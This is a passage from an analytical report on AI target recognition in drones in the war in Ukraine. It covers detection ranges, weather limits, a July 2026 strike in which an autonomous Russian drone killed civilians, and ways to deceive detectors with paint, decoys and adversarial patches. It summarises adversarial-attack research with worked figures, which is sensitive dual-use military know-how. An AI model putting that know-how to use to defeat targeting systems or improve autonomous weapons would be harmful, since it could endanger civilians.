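CSIS also reports that target recognition range has grown from 300 metres to an average of 1 kilometre in combat, and to 2 kilometres in the best conditions. Other accounts give shorter distances. A manufacturer quoted by the Institute for the Study of War said in May 2025 that FPV cameras could not recognise targets at 500 metres. The TFL-1 module guides a drone over only the last 400 to 500 metres, according to Velhan, in *AI gives Ukrainian FPV drones battlefield boost*.

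Better cameras could explain much of the difference. Under the Johnson criteria, a target must span eight pixels to be recognised. With the cheap camera in the example above, a vehicle 2.4 metres high spans that many only within about 100 metres. Recognising it at 1 kilometre would require ten times as many pixels per degree, from a higher-resolution sensor or a narrower field of view. Some of the longer ranges may also refer to detecting or locking on to an object rather than recognising it.

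### Hidden and moving targets

Ihor Matviyuk, the director of the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, gave a much less favourable figure in 2026. "Automatic targeting allows us to capture less than half of the targets," he told Air Force Times. Matviyuk blamed camouflage, but thought the technology was effective in large offensives, where vehicles move in the open. His figure is also an estimate, not based on a count, but a manufacturer has little reason to understate what such systems can do.

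Soldiers whom Euromaidan Press interviewed in 2025 were also unimpressed. Bohdan, a drone pilot in the 110th Mechanized Brigade, called AI targeting "raw, unfinished tech" that copes badly with a vehicle on uneven ground. Heorhii Volkov, who commands a drone unit in the Khartiia Brigade, said that trees confuse the software and that it can mistake shiny puddles for vehicles. Volkov said the AI is most useful when a target is already burning. In one attack on a concealed vehicle, Volkov's team switched it on only after the first hit.

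CSIS reports that VGI-9 can strike targets moving at up to 80 km/h, and a rival system, ZIR, at up to 64 km/h. These figures seem to conflict with the complaints, but they give the fastest target a system can handle, not how often it succeeds. A lorry on a straight, open road is much easier to follow than one bouncing along a track between trees.

Quality also varied. Viktor Sakharchuk, head of the drone software company Twist Robotics, told Euromaidan Press that Ukrainian units first used AI-guided drones on a large scale in March 2024 and had lost interest by June. He said another company had sold cheap kits without training, and badly configured systems had missed their targets. In June 2025 the Institute for the Study of War concluded that neither side had yet used AI drones at scale. It quoted a manufacturer who considered terminal guidance "mediocre" on tactical frontline drones but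 said it normally worked on longer-range fixed-wing drones.

### Following is easier than finding

Matviyuk's "less than half" and Bondar's 70–80% cover different sets of targets. Bondar's figure covers attacks, most of them on something a pilot had already found. Matviyuk was talking about all targets, including those under nets and branches that the software never marks. When terminal guidance begins, the pilot has already done the detection and classification described in the first section, and only tracking remains.

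A tracker also has far fewer chances than a detector to mistake something else for the target. Suppose that one in every 100,000 positions in an image resembles the target closely enough to produce a false match. A tracker that searches 1,000 positions around the target's last known position has about a 1% chance of finding a false match in a given frame. A detector that searches the whole image, about 400,000 positions, will find four on average. Making the detector stricter would reduce false matches, but it would also miss more of the vehicles that show only a wheel or part of a turret.

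If a drone has to both find and hit its targets, the two rates multiply. With software that finds 45% of the targets and guidance that hits 75% of those, the drone hits about 34% of the targets present. A high success rate for terminal guidance therefore doesn't show that a drone could search for targets by itself. Identifying targets would be a further problem. Bondar told the Kyiv Independent that the software can tell a vehicle from a person but cannot reliably tell a soldier from a civilian, partly because most of Ukraine's training footage comes from cheap analogue cameras.

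### Fog at Pokrovsk

In late October 2025, thick fog covered much of eastern Ukraine, where drones were making up for a shortage of infantry. Russian troops used the fog to enter the city of Pokrovsk on motorcycles and in cars. Ukraine's 7th Rapid Response Corps acknowledged that the fog reduced "opportunities for our aerial reconnaissance", according to Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine dominates with drones—until fog arrives in Pokrovsk* (2025).

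The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Partial Battlefield Air Interdiction Enabled Recent Russian Advances in Pokrovsk* (2025) cites a senior Ukrainian officer who said that 30 to 40 Russian soldiers could slip into the city at a time in rain or fog, compared with no more than 10 in good weather. These figures depend on how many soldiers Russia sent as well as how many the drones missed, and commanders who expect fog to hide their troops will send more of them. The institute judged that the weather had contributed to the Russian advance, but that months of attacks on Ukrainian supply routes had mattered more.

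In some areas, fog did not stop the drones. Conflict Intelligence Team's *When the Fog of War Is Real* (2025) found that near Dobropillia, Ukrainian reconnaissance sometimes detected Russian columns late, but Ukrainian forces still usually destroyed the armoured vehicles before they reached their objectives. In the Zaporizhzhia region, fog seemed to have little effect on the fighting.

David Axe, a journalist who follows the drone war closely, makes a stronger claim for the new software. In fog, a pilot without such help may have to get within about 15 metres of a vehicle to make out its shape, but drones with AI targeting can pick out vehicles in poor visibility, according to Axe (2025), in *Fog Can Blind FPV Drones & Jamming Can Ground Them*. Some advantage is plausible. A correlation score ignores the overall contrast of an image, so a faint vehicle can match almost as well as a clear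 one until the camera's noise takes over:

score ≈ 1 / √(1 + (noise / remaining variation)²)

Suppose the grey levels in the patch vary by 20 in clear air and the camera's noise is 2. With a visibility of 500 metres, the contrast law from the first section gives these scores.

| Distance to vehicle | Contrast left | Matching score |
|---|---|---|
| 125 m | 38% | 0.97 |
| 250 m | 14% | 0.82 |
| 375 m | 5% | 0.47 |
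| 500 m | 2% | 0.20 |

A tracker could thus hold on to a vehicle that a pilot can barely make out, but beyond a certain point the match deteriorates quickly. The calculation slightly overstates the tracker's performance because it assumes a clean stored picture. Software that amplifies the remaining contrast can't recover a vehicle that has disappeared into the noise.

Fog and jamming together are worse than either alone, because fog forces the drone to get closer before the pilot can lock on. If visibility drops to 150 metres, the distances in the table shrink in proportion, and the drone must be within 75 metres to reach a score of 0.82. A jammer with a radius of 300 metres will have cut the pilot's connection well before that. In clear air, the pilot could have locked on from outside the jammer's range. A fibre-optic drone avoids this problem because jamming doesn't affect its cable, so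 the pilot can keep searching at close range.

Axe reports that some Ukrainian units also use ground robots to spot targets, and that others locate Russian assault groups by listening to their radios before sending in drones. These methods narrow the area to search, much as position updates do for StormBreaker.

### Cold, ice and what thermal cameras restore

In February 2026, temperatures at the front fell to −20 °C. A soldier named Ali described how an interceptor drone's camera froze in flight and ruined the mission (Wojazer and Vermaak, 2026, *Bitter cold complicates Ukraine's drone defence*). Ice can form on lenses, and moist air fogs them. Ice also makes propeller blades thicker and heavier and reduces lift on winged drones, according to *Russia turns to an old ally in its war against Ukrainian drones*.

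The combination of wind, high humidity, precipitation and temperatures around freezing is often more dangerous for drones than hard frost, an engineer at a Ukrainian drone school says in РБК-Україна's *Зима на фронті* (December 2026). Most drones have an official lower limit of about −10 °C, but well-prepared crews fly them at −28 °C, according to 24 Канал's *Як мороз та сніг на фронті змінюють війну дронів і наземних роботів* (2026). The same article says that ice on an antenna distorts its signal. A drone near the edge of its range can therefore lose its connection without any jamming.

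Cold also drains batteries. An instructor gave РБК-Україна the example of a reconnaissance drone that can fly for about an hour in summer but only 40 minutes in winter. If the drone needs 15 minutes to reach its search area and 15 to return, its time there falls from 30 minutes to 10. It may then have to turn back before a vehicle leaves its cover, even though its camera still works.

Winter also makes targets easier to find, because bare trees hide less and tracks in the snow lead to people and vehicles. Frozen ground gives thermal cameras more contrast, but manufacturers warned РБК-Україна that thermal reconnaissance does not improve in all conditions. A parked vehicle cools down within hours, and ice on the lens or dense fog can still block its heat. On bright days, glare from the snow overexposes images from ordinary cameras.

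The winter of 2026–27 has so far been a milder test. Russian armour returned with the fog in November, including in an attack towards Dobropillia on 11 November, according to *The winter fog has arrived. Expect Russian tanks* (Axe, 2026). *Russian troops love fog* (Axe, 2026) reported that by 27 November there had been much less fog than Russian troops wanted. *The Russians Attacked Under Fog* (Axe, 2026) credits Ukraine's Dart drones with seeing through the fog in one attack, though a few Russians got past. If Ukrainian forces stop more attacks this winter than last, the milder weather will be part of the reason.

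### Wide use by late 2026

Ukraine now uses AI drones at scale, although the institute judged in June 2025 that nobody was doing so. Ukrainian units began to use AI targeting on large numbers of short-range FPV drones in 2025 and on longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026, according to Axe's newsletter Trench Art. A defence source told Janes (2026) in September that Ukraine had fired more than 10,000 Hornet attack drones in three months, most of them with AI guidance and targeting. By comparison, CSIS reports that Ukraine bought 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in the whole of 2024, when it produced about 2 million drones in total. By August 2026 more than 200 Ukrainian companies were working on drones that use AI, and the defence ministry wanted machine vision on every drone at the front, according to ForUA's *ШІ почав контролювати безпілотники на полі бою* (2026).

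The defence ministry and Brave1, the government's defence technology cluster, tested terminal guidance from seven companies against moving ground targets. Six passed, and the organisers recommended their systems for purchase, as Шподарева (2026) reported in September in *Дрони з ШІ самі знаходять і знищують цілі*. This is stronger evidence than a manufacturer's specification because the buyer ran the test. But the pass rate counts companies and doesn't measure how often the drones hit, and a pass on a test range is weak evidence of performance in a foggy, jammed and wooded part of the front.

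Ukraine's defence minister counted 819,737 successful drone strikes in 2025, all confirmed on video, according to Kyiv Post's *Ukraine Drone Troops Claim Big Russian Kill Scores* (2026). That total doesn't show the success rate, which can fall while hits rise if units launch enough drones. In 2025 Max Makarchuk, the head of AI at Brave1, told Euromaidan Press that the percentage of drones hitting their targets was constantly decreasing.

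Some of the newer software also helps pilots find targets. One user told Мартищенко, in *«Знайшов – уразив. Уже без оператора»*, that the AI can mark a target from a kilometre away, when the pilot may not see it. If such cases are common, automatic detection has improved since soldiers complained about puddles and trees. But pilots notice the targets the software marks, and they can't count the camouflaged vehicles that both they and the software missed.

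## The drone strike in Zaporizhzhia, July 2026: a target chosen without an operator

On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians near a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia. No pilot had marked a target for it (Ukrainian pilots do this before terminal guidance takes over), and nobody could have called off the attack, because the drone had no radio link. The New York Times reported in August that onboard software had chosen the final target, citing Ukrainian officials and experts who had examined wreckage. The evidence that Russia designed the drone to work this way is fairly strong, but there is much less evidence of what the software recognised on that flight.

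### The strike and the drone

The drone was flying in a group of about six towards the city, which lies 14 kilometres from the front. It failed to get round an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering there, according to DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026). The dead were Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksiy Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpiy, 48. The regional governor, Ivan Fedorov, said on the day that the drone had struck the gas station's grounds and damaged cars, and he counted nine injured, including an eight-year-old boy, as reported in prm.ua's *In Zaporizhia, a Russian drone attacked a gas station*. The two accounts differ slightly on where the drone hit. They can both be right if the building stands beside the station, but neither gives a distance.

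The drone was a Molniya, a small winged aircraft made of foam and plywood that Russian volunteers first built in garages. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* puts its initial cost at about $300 and reports some 2,200 launches of one version in September 2025 alone. An ordinary Molniya has simple terminal guidance, which follows a moving, high-contrast object once an operator has locked on to it. This software could not have picked out a stationary propane tank that no operator had marked. The Molniyas in Zaporizhzhia carried a camera and an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a computer module for robots that costs a few hundred dollars, but no antenna.

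Meduza (2026), a Russian news outlet in exile, summarises how Ukrainian experts think the weapon works. An operator programs the drone to fly to a particular place, such as a petrol station. On the way, the drone can navigate by stored images of the terrain. Near the station, the software searches for kinds of object it was trained to recognise, such as propane tanks, picks one and steers the drone towards it.

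Under the US definition, whether this drone was fully autonomous, as most reports call it, depends on what the operator selected. If the software could attack only objects at that one station, the operator arguably chose the target and the drone chose the aim point, much as a semi-autonomous bomb does. If it would have dived at any propane tank it detected, including one behind a house on the way, the drone chose the target itself. The code should show whether the search had a boundary, but the published accounts don't mention one.

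### How good the evidence is

| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| Russian drones used in Zaporizhzhia carried Jetson Orin modules | Reporters saw and photographed two wrecks, and Nvidia recognised its product |
| The fatal drone had this module and no antenna | Ukrainian investigators |
| Its group sent no radio signals | Ukrainian air-defence officials |
| The code listed kinds of object to attack | Ukrainian officials and experts who read it |
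| The software chose a propane tank on this flight | Inference from the code and the location |

Meduza points out that the Times did not show the wreck of the drone that killed the three people. It is also unclear which computer the code came from. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* refers to modules from both this attack and intact test drones. If investigators read the code on another drone, the fatal one may have carried a different version. No independent laboratory seems to have published an examination. Neither Meduza nor The Insider, another Russian outlet in exile, includes any Russian comment on the strike. OECD's *AI-Guided Russian Drone Kills Three Civilians in Ukraine* (2026) calls the strike one of the first "confirmed" cases, but it is an AI-generated summary of press reports and adds no evidence.

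An earlier warning makes the Ukrainian account more credible. On 3 July, three days before the deaths, DSnews (2026) reported that Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio specialist who advises Ukraine's defence minister, had warned that Russia had begun using autonomous Molniyas on a large scale in Zaporizhzhia. He also described one with only a camera and a computer on board that had struck a Ukrainian facility. The claim that Russia was using autonomous Molniyas was therefore not invented to explain the deaths, although it also came from the Ukrainian side.

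The drone's hardware suggests target recognition but does not prove it. A drone flying to fixed coordinates would also be radio-silent, as would one controlled through a fibre-optic cable, though the reports mention no cable. DroneXL argues that a drone flying to fixed coordinates would have no use for a Jetson. But it could use one to navigate by images of the ground, and DroneXL itself says the same module did this in an earlier Russian drone. This explanation is less likely because a cheaper computer the size of a credit card is enough for visual navigation, and Russia already uses one in some Molniyas (Molfar Intelligence Institute and AIN, 2026). The strongest evidence for target recognition is the code, which outsiders have not been able to check.

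### Why the drone hit a wall

The investigators' account describes a failure of flight. Winged drones need room to turn. One flying at an assumed 20 metres per second in a 45-degree bank follows a circle with

radius = speed² / (9.8 × tan 45°) ≈ 41 metres

The drone has to begin turning at least 32 metres from the wall, 1.6 seconds before impact, to clear a building edge 15 metres to one side. It may have detected the building too late or not at all, which would also make this a perception failure. A network trained to find propane tanks and pumps doesn't detect walls unless its developers have trained it to do that too.

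If the drone had already locked on to a propane tank, its camera had a clear line of sight to the tank, and flying straight along that line should have taken it there without hitting the building. Wind could have pushed it aside, or it could have lost sight of the tank in a turn. It could also have been following its programmed route when it hit the building, in which case it crashed before choosing any target. DroneXL reports that the software did choose a target, "most likely" the propane tanks, but doesn't explain how the investigators know.

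The software might also have mistaken something near the wall, such as a water heater or a parked van, for a tank and steered towards it. Vadym Kushnikov of the Kharkiv Aviation Institute told the Times that the Russians had trained the weapon in simulation, and a network trained on simulated objects faces a distribution shift when it processes images of real ones. But no published evidence points to a particular mistake. Finding one would require the drone's last camera images or a record of its detections, and no account mentions either.

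There is much better evidence that Russia meant to attack the petrol station. Local air-defence officials told the Times that the tests had focused on pumps and propane tanks, along with military recruitment offices. Zaporizhzhia's acting mayor, Regina Kharchenko, told CNN that drones hit petrol stations in the city 54 times in the 24 days to 27 July and killed four people. Her count doesn't separate autonomous drones from others, but it makes an accidental choice of site very unlikely. Russia had already attacked stations in three regions in late June, according to the Kyiv Independent's *Russian attacks kill 7, injure 70 across Ukraine over past day* (2026).

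The best-supported explanation is therefore a deliberate attack on a civilian site by a drone that crashed short of its aim point. Better target recognition would not have protected the people at the station. If the drone had hit a propane tank, as its users apparently wanted, the explosion could have killed more of them. An engineer might record the flight as a failure and the recognition software as untested, but that record would leave out the decision to send an armed drone to a petrol station.

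### The V2U and the market at Velykyi Burluk

Before Russia began test flights of AI-guided Molniyas in May 2026, it had tested self-targeting for several months on another drone, the V2U. The V2U carries up to 3 kilograms of explosive. Ukraine's military intelligence agency says the drone can search for and select targets by itself, according to Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia’s new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025). The V2U too has a Jetson Orin, and CSIS reports that it runs YOLOv5, an older detector of the YOLO family. CSIS also says the drone recognises vehicles, infrastructure and human activity by contrast, shape and motion "rather than semantic classification". That is hard to reconcile with YOLOv5, which gives a class label to every object it detects.

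The best-known V2U attack took place on 24 May 2025. According to Calibre Defence's *Russia's V2U autonomous drone is striking targets in Ukraine*, Beskrestnov reported that seven of the drones formed a circle above the village of Velykyi Burluk and then dived at cars and people in the market. CSIS, describing what appears to be the same incident, says the drones left a preplanned mission after detecting the vehicles and civilians. It takes this as a sign that they selected targets independently and made decisions as a group.

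An observer on the ground could see the drones circle and dive, but not whether they had abandoned a plan. Somebody would have had to read the plan from a recovered computer to know that, and CSIS doesn't say that anyone did. An operator may also have directed the drones. CSIS reports that V2Us intercepted in June and July 2025 still had modems for the mobile phone network, and that only those intercepted in October and November had none. The later drones are much better evidence of autonomy than the attack on the market. OECD's *Russian AI Drone V2U Autonomously Attacks Civilians in Ukraine* (2025) also mentions attacks at markets, but it is another AI-generated summary and may be based on the same report by Beskrestnov.

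CSIS is more careful about how the drones fly together. It suggests that they recognise each other by coloured markings on their wings, but says this is an inference it cannot confirm. Overall, it judges that Russia has "likely" used a fully autonomous drone in combat.

Kateryna Bondar of CSIS called the Zaporizhzhia strike the first documented case in which a Russian drone with autonomous targeting killed civilians. Her claim is limited to Russian drones and civilian deaths, and autonomous drones may have killed soldiers earlier. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) describes a claim by Ukrainian drone developer Alexander Kokhanovskyy that ten Ukrainian drones in a "Terminator mode" killed Russian soldiers near Chasiv Yar in about mid-2024. Ukraine has not confirmed it. Former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov has said that Ukraine is testing drones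 in Crimea that choose their own targets. No deaths from those tests had been reported by August.

Attacks on petrol stations continued after July. On 3 August, a strike in the Dnipropetrovsk region killed three people, including a child, and another injured three in Zaporizhzhia. ZMINA's *Russian strike on petrol station in Ukraine’s Dnipropetrovsk Oblast kills three* (2026) reports both strikes but does not describe either drone as autonomous. On 12 August, Ukrainian intelligence announced that it had found a Jetson Orin in a Russian S-71M cruise missile. No second fatal strike with comparable evidence of autonomous targeting seems to have become public by early December 2026.

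### What a drone without a link leaves behind

A piloted drone sends its pictures to someone who can record them. If it hits the wrong vehicle, the recording shows the vehicle, the approach and often the pilot's mistake. A drone without a link keeps any pictures its software saves on board, where the explosion may destroy them. Small Wars Journal notes that such weapons may leave few operator logs or video feeds, which makes it harder to check whether an attack was lawful. A drone that fails to recognise its target, flies past it and crashes in a field leaves even less evidence, and nobody may ever connect the wreck with a miss.

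Investigators can still learn a good deal about the design from wreckage. An intact drone without an antenna is strong evidence that nobody was controlling it by radio, but on a burnt one the antenna may have broken off. Stored terrain images indicate the planned route. A list of labels in the code shows what the developers wanted the software to find, but not what it found on a particular flight. Investigators need a log with times, bounding boxes and confidence scores to establish that.

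Counting wrecks does not give a failure rate, because some outcomes leave more evidence than others. Suppose that, of 100 drones, 50 hit the right object, 20 hit the wrong one and 30 crash without exploding. If investigators can read the computers of 10% of the drones that exploded and 60% of those that did not, they will have 25 computers, 7 from explosions and 18 from crashes. Crashes would make up 72% of the sample but 30% of the flights. Drones that hit the wrong object, which matter most here, would supply two of the 25 computers.

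Investigators who can read the drone's computer could copy its recognition network, run it on pictures of petrol stations, houses and vehicles in different weather, and count its misses and false detections at the confidence threshold set in the code. Outsiders can do this with few weapons. The test would measure recognition much better than the strike can, though only for the recovered software version and the chosen pictures. It would not measure how well the drone flies. No such test of the Molniya or the V2U has been published.

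Colonel Serhiy Minaiev, who commands the air defences of Zaporizhzhia, told the Times that the Russian developers are looking for the system's mistakes to fix them. Beskrestnov suggested something similar in May 2025, when V2Us were flying 30 to 50 missions a day. Calibre Defence points out that the Russians can find these mistakes only if they recover the drones or get the information back some other way. A second drone could film the attack, and the reconnaissance version of the V2U lands by parachute, so its users can collect its recordings.

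They may not need a low error rate, however. Molfar and AIN argue that even if the algorithms were wrong 25% of the time, the number of cheap drones would make up for it. That is reasonable for an attacker who counts only hits, but using more drones also means more errors that endanger people nearby. At that rate, a thousand drones would make 250 errors, and some of those drones would explode beside walls where people had taken shelter.

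## Paint, decoys and altered images: attempts to deceive recognition

In late May 2026, photographs began to show Russian supply trucks with black-and-white stripes. Russian military bloggers say the stripes protect the trucks against the targeting software on Ukrainian drones, but nobody has published a measurement of the effect. In one test of other methods, nets, branches and similar camouflage lowered a detector's score by about a third. Computer-designed patterns meant to mislead a neural network severely degrade its performance when they are edited into images. They have less effect when printed and filmed from the air, and in one trial they had no detectable effect.

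### Striped trucks

The photographs show Ural and KAMAZ trucks in at least two patterns, according to TWZ's *Russian Trucks Get ‘Dazzle’ Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones*. Modern Ghana's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* reports that a blogger captioned one photograph "An attempt to confuse the guidance systems of enemy drones". Ukraine was then increasing its attacks on supply vehicles as far as 200 kilometres behind the front, partly with Hornet drones. A Hornet's software can flag an object for an operator to select, and the drone then dives at it, according to the broadcaster RFE/RL.

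In the Radionavigation Laboratory's *Dazzle Camouflage Confuses AI Drones* (2026), Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, attributes the effect to distribution shift, meaning that the paint makes a truck look unlike the images the network was trained on. A person can still recognize the truck easily. Humphreys doesn't expect any one pattern to work for long, because Ukraine would retrain its software on thousands of images of striped vehicles, Russia would change the paint, and the cycle would start again.

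The public evidence on whether the stripes work consists of opinions. Major Mykola Kolesnyk, who commands a Ukrainian drone regiment, said that drones would hit the trucks however Russia painted them, according to UNITED24 Media's *Russia’s “Zebra” Vehicles Are Still Easy Prey for Ukrainian Drones, Commander Says*. Brave1 told RFE/RL that Russia keeps testing new camouflage and Ukraine keeps adapting, but gave no details. An expert quoted in RUSI's *Why Russian trucks in Ukraine are covered in ‘zebra’ camouflage* (2026) thinks the effect depends on the drone's sensors and algorithms, and on how it combines its ordinary and thermal cameras. Settling the question would require flying the same drone at the same truck with and without the paint. Counting burnt trucks would not be enough, because striped trucks may use more dangerous roads than plain ones.

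Navies painted "dazzle" patterns on ships in the First World War so that enemies would misjudge a ship's speed, direction and distance. SOFX's *Russia revives WWI era dazzle camouflage on Kamaz trucks* cites the Ukrainian outlet Defense Express, which points out that recognition software doesn't rely on the same visual cues. The precedent is therefore weak evidence that paint can deceive such software.

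The stripes can mislead a network only if the camera can resolve them. The cheap drone camera in the section on Ukraine has 6 pixels per degree, so a stripe 30 centimetres wide fills one pixel at about 100 metres. From further away the stripes blur into grey. With a better camera, the deception would start at a longer range. Once an operator has marked the truck, the paint may help the drone, because a simple tracker compares grey levels and a high-contrast truck stands out from the road. The stripes are therefore more likely to work against software that searches by itself than against a pilot with a tracker.

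### Tyres, decoys and a cardboard box

In 2023, images showed tyres on the wings of parked Russian bombers and other valuable aircraft. According to RFE/RL, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said in 2024 that tyres on the wings make it hard for many computer-vision models to recognise a plane. Moore named no model and gave no numbers. The tyres are probably meant to confuse long-range missiles that compare the view from the nose with a stored image of an aircraft. Russia has also painted the outlines of aircraft and submarines on bare concrete, apparently to attract such missiles.

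Decoys such as painted outlines work by causing a false detection, whereas tyres and stripes work by making the software miss a real target. Ukrainian officials told the Washington Post in 2022 that wooden copies of rocket launchers had drawn at least ten Russian cruise missiles within weeks. Russian drone crews had picked those targets on video, so the decoys fooled people rather than recognition software. Both armies also use inflatable tanks and launchers, but there seems to be no public count of how often recognition software attacks one. Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine uses AI to guide long-range drone strikes through electronic warfare* reports the Ukrainian defence ministry's claim that its software tells decoys from real equipment by shape, surface texture and heat, but gives no error rate. Decoys also waste less of the enemy's money when they draw cheap drones, because a Hornet reportedly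 costs $6,000 while a cruise missile costs a million dollars or more.

The best-known test of people against a detector is an anecdote that Paul Scharre, a former US Army Ranger who writes about military AI, tells in *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). He attributes it to an official at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. For six days, Marines walked around a robot so that engineers could train it to detect people. Eight Marines then tried to reach it undetected, and all succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two crept up under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a fir tree. The robot had learned to recognise walking Marines, and these five did not look like people walking.

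Scharre's account doesn't include the detector's design, its confidence threshold or any recordings. Even if the eight attempts were independent, their success is compatible with a detector that catches up to 31% of such attempts. The story is still good evidence that people with no knowledge of the software could beat this prototype on their first try.

### How a small change can mislead a network

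Someone who has a copy of the network can calculate a deception instead of guessing. An adversarial example is an image that an attacker has altered slightly so that a network gets it wrong. If *x* is the original image and *d* the change, the attacker looks for

the *d* that maximises error(*x* + *d*), with no pixel changed by more than ε

where ε is small enough that a person notices nothing. Ian Goodfellow and colleagues explained in 2014 why such tiny changes can have a large effect: a picture has many pixels, and the attacker can make all the small effects point the same way.

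Suppose a network classifies a picture of 100 by 100 pixels as a truck with 90% confidence, which is a score difference of 2.2 in the formula from the section on Project Maven. Suppose also that changing any one pixel by one grey level moves that difference by only 0.0002. An attacker who changes all 10,000 pixels by two levels, each in whichever direction lowers the difference, lowers it by 10,000 × 2 × 0.0002 = 4. The difference falls to −1.8 and the confidence to 14%. If the same two-level changes are made in random directions, their effects mostly cancel. The difference then typically moves by √10,000 × 2 × 0.0002 = 0.04, a hundredth as much as under the attack, and the confidence stays at about 90%.

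An attack on one network often harms another trained on similar pictures for the same task, because the two learn partly similar features. If the second network responds in the same direction as the first at 55% of the pixels, where chance would give 50%, a tenth of the effect remains. The difference then falls by 0.4 and the confidence only to 86%. This is still ten times the effect of random noise, but it is no longer enough to hide the truck.

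Patterns designed to fool one aerial model can have little effect on others. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) used two networks to design patterns for vehicle roofs, then tested them in simulation on a range of other networks. Against each of the four detectors, the designed pattern succeeded at most 2.6 percentage points more often than a control pattern of the same size. It did better against some networks that label every pixel instead of drawing boxes.

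### Printed patterns outdoors

An attacker can't alter every pixel that an enemy's camera records, so physical attacks use a patch, a printed pattern that covers a small part of the scene but can be as garish as the printer allows. A patch is less effective once printed and filmed than in its digital form, because printers can't reproduce all the colours on a screen, the pattern has to fit on a flat part of the vehicle, and sunlight and viewing angle change its appearance. Distance also removes fine detail. In the simulation by Shrestha and colleagues, each pixel covered 5.6 centimetres of ground. A decal 2 metres wide spanned about 36 pixels, although its design was 256 dots wide, so the camera averaged out the finer detail.

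In *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, Du, Chen and colleagues (2021) printed patches to hide cars from aerial detection. They report that the first tests on aerial images were entirely digital. Woo and Lee (2026) compare digital and outdoor results for such patches in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*. They used YOLOv3, an old YOLO detector, and gave the attacker full access to it. The table gives the detector's mean average precision, on a scale of 0 to 100, with the patches digitally inserted into aerial images.

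| Images | No patch | Designed patch on roof | Designed strips around car | Random pattern on roof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 56.2 | 6.0 | 7.5 | 20.0 |
| Simulated weather and lighting | 34.2 | 7.1 | 9.5 | 16.5 |

The designed patch almost eliminated detection, but a random pattern reduced it about 70% as much, so much of the loss came from covering the roof with anything at all. Simulated rain, fog, snow and changes of light lowered the detector's accuracy without a patch but did not lower it further with one, perhaps because it was already so low.

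For the outdoor test, a team filmed three cars in sun and in shade, from a building about 40 metres up and from a drone at about 60 metres. The roof patch measured about 1.2 by 0.8 metres. In the footage from the building, it cut the detector's average confidence that an object was present to between 20% and 34% of its normal level. Strips laid around the car had reduced confidence most in the edited images, but in the outdoor test they cut it to 43% of normal in one case and 75% in another. Woo and Lee suggest that small errors in placing the strips spoil their effect, while a roof patch moves with the car. In the drone footage, the roof patch cut confidence to between 21% and 75% of normal.

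These are ratios of confidence scores, and no detection rates exist for the outdoor test. A car that normally scores 0.9 would score about 0.2 or 0.3 with the patch, so a detector with a threshold of 0.5 would miss it, but one with a threshold of 0.1 would still report it. The sample is also small, since 7,351 frames at 25 frames per second amount to less than five minutes of video. The outdoor results include no random pattern for comparison and no rain or fog. Woo and Lee also credit Du and colleagues in their table, so the measurements may be about five years old.

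Shrestha and colleagues detected no effect when they printed their decals and photographed them. The trial was too small to show that the decals fail, because the true success rate could have been as high as 13.3%, above the 12.1% they had found in simulation. They also cite Hartnett and colleagues, who tested printed patches against overhead detectors and concluded that the real threat may be lower than earlier work suggested.

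The outdoor results differ partly because they measure different things. A patch can cut the confidence of the network it was designed for by two-thirds and still rarely hide a vehicle from it. An army painting its trucks would face a harder problem, because it would not have the enemy's network to design against and its trucks would get muddy.

A newer approach recolours the whole vehicle. Fang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*, used an image generator to make vehicles match their surroundings and also mislead a detector. Average precision fell by more than 38%, and the method also worked on detectors it had not been designed for. Some of the team work at the US Army Research Laboratory. If someone could paint such designs on real vehicles, the designs would avoid the weakness Humphreys sees in the stripes,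 because they are meant to escape people's notice too. But the team measured the 38% drop on edited pictures, and a pattern matched to one field would no longer match in the next. For moving vehicles, Fang and colleagues suggest matching something common to the whole type of scene.

### Nets, branches and retraining

There is better evidence for ordinary military camouflage than for any calculated pattern. In *Domain shift-robust object detection with GenAI image editing*, Stein, Eker and colleagues (2026), most of them at the Dutch research organisation TNO, trained a detector on 360 photographs of 15 kinds of military vehicle without camouflage. They tested it on 303 photographs of vehicles with real camouflage. To see how much accuracy they could recover, they then retrained it in two ways, either covering parts of the training pictures with black bars or using an image generator to draw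 camouflage onto them. The scores are again mean average precision from 0 to 100.

| Test photographs | Original training | With black bars | With generated camouflage |
|---|---|---|---|
| No camouflage | 86.6 | 87.5 | 87.7 |
| Foliage | 54.1 | 58.6 | 74.2 |
| Netting | 60.4 | 68.5 | 74.8 |
| Multi-spectral covers | 75.4 | 71.2 | 70.9 |
| All camouflage | 56.8 | 62.6 | 69.9 |

Camouflage lowered the detector's score by 29.8 points. Retraining on generated pictures recovered 13.1 of those points, or 44%, without lowering the score on bare vehicles. It also took fewer resources than Humphreys's "thousands of images" suggests. Stein and colleagues used 1,080 generated pictures and no photographs of camouflaged vehicles in this version, so a defender doesn't have to wait for many pictures of a new paint scheme.

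The multi-spectral row shows the limit of this shortcut. These covers are designed to hide a vehicle from more than one kind of sensor. The generator produced poor imitations of them, and training on those pictures lowered the detector's score. After Stein and colleagues tuned the generator with 14 real examples and increased the share of generated pictures, the score on these covers rose to 79.8. The score for all camouflage was 64.9, lower than with the untuned generator, because the detector did worse on other types.

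The test photographs are close-ups taken from the ground, in which the vehicle usually remains clearly visible. The detector's main difficulty was telling similar vehicles apart, such as one tank from another. Finding a tank under netting in a wood is harder for a drone, which fits the Ukrainian manufacturer's complaint about camouflage.

### An altered stop sign in glare and fog

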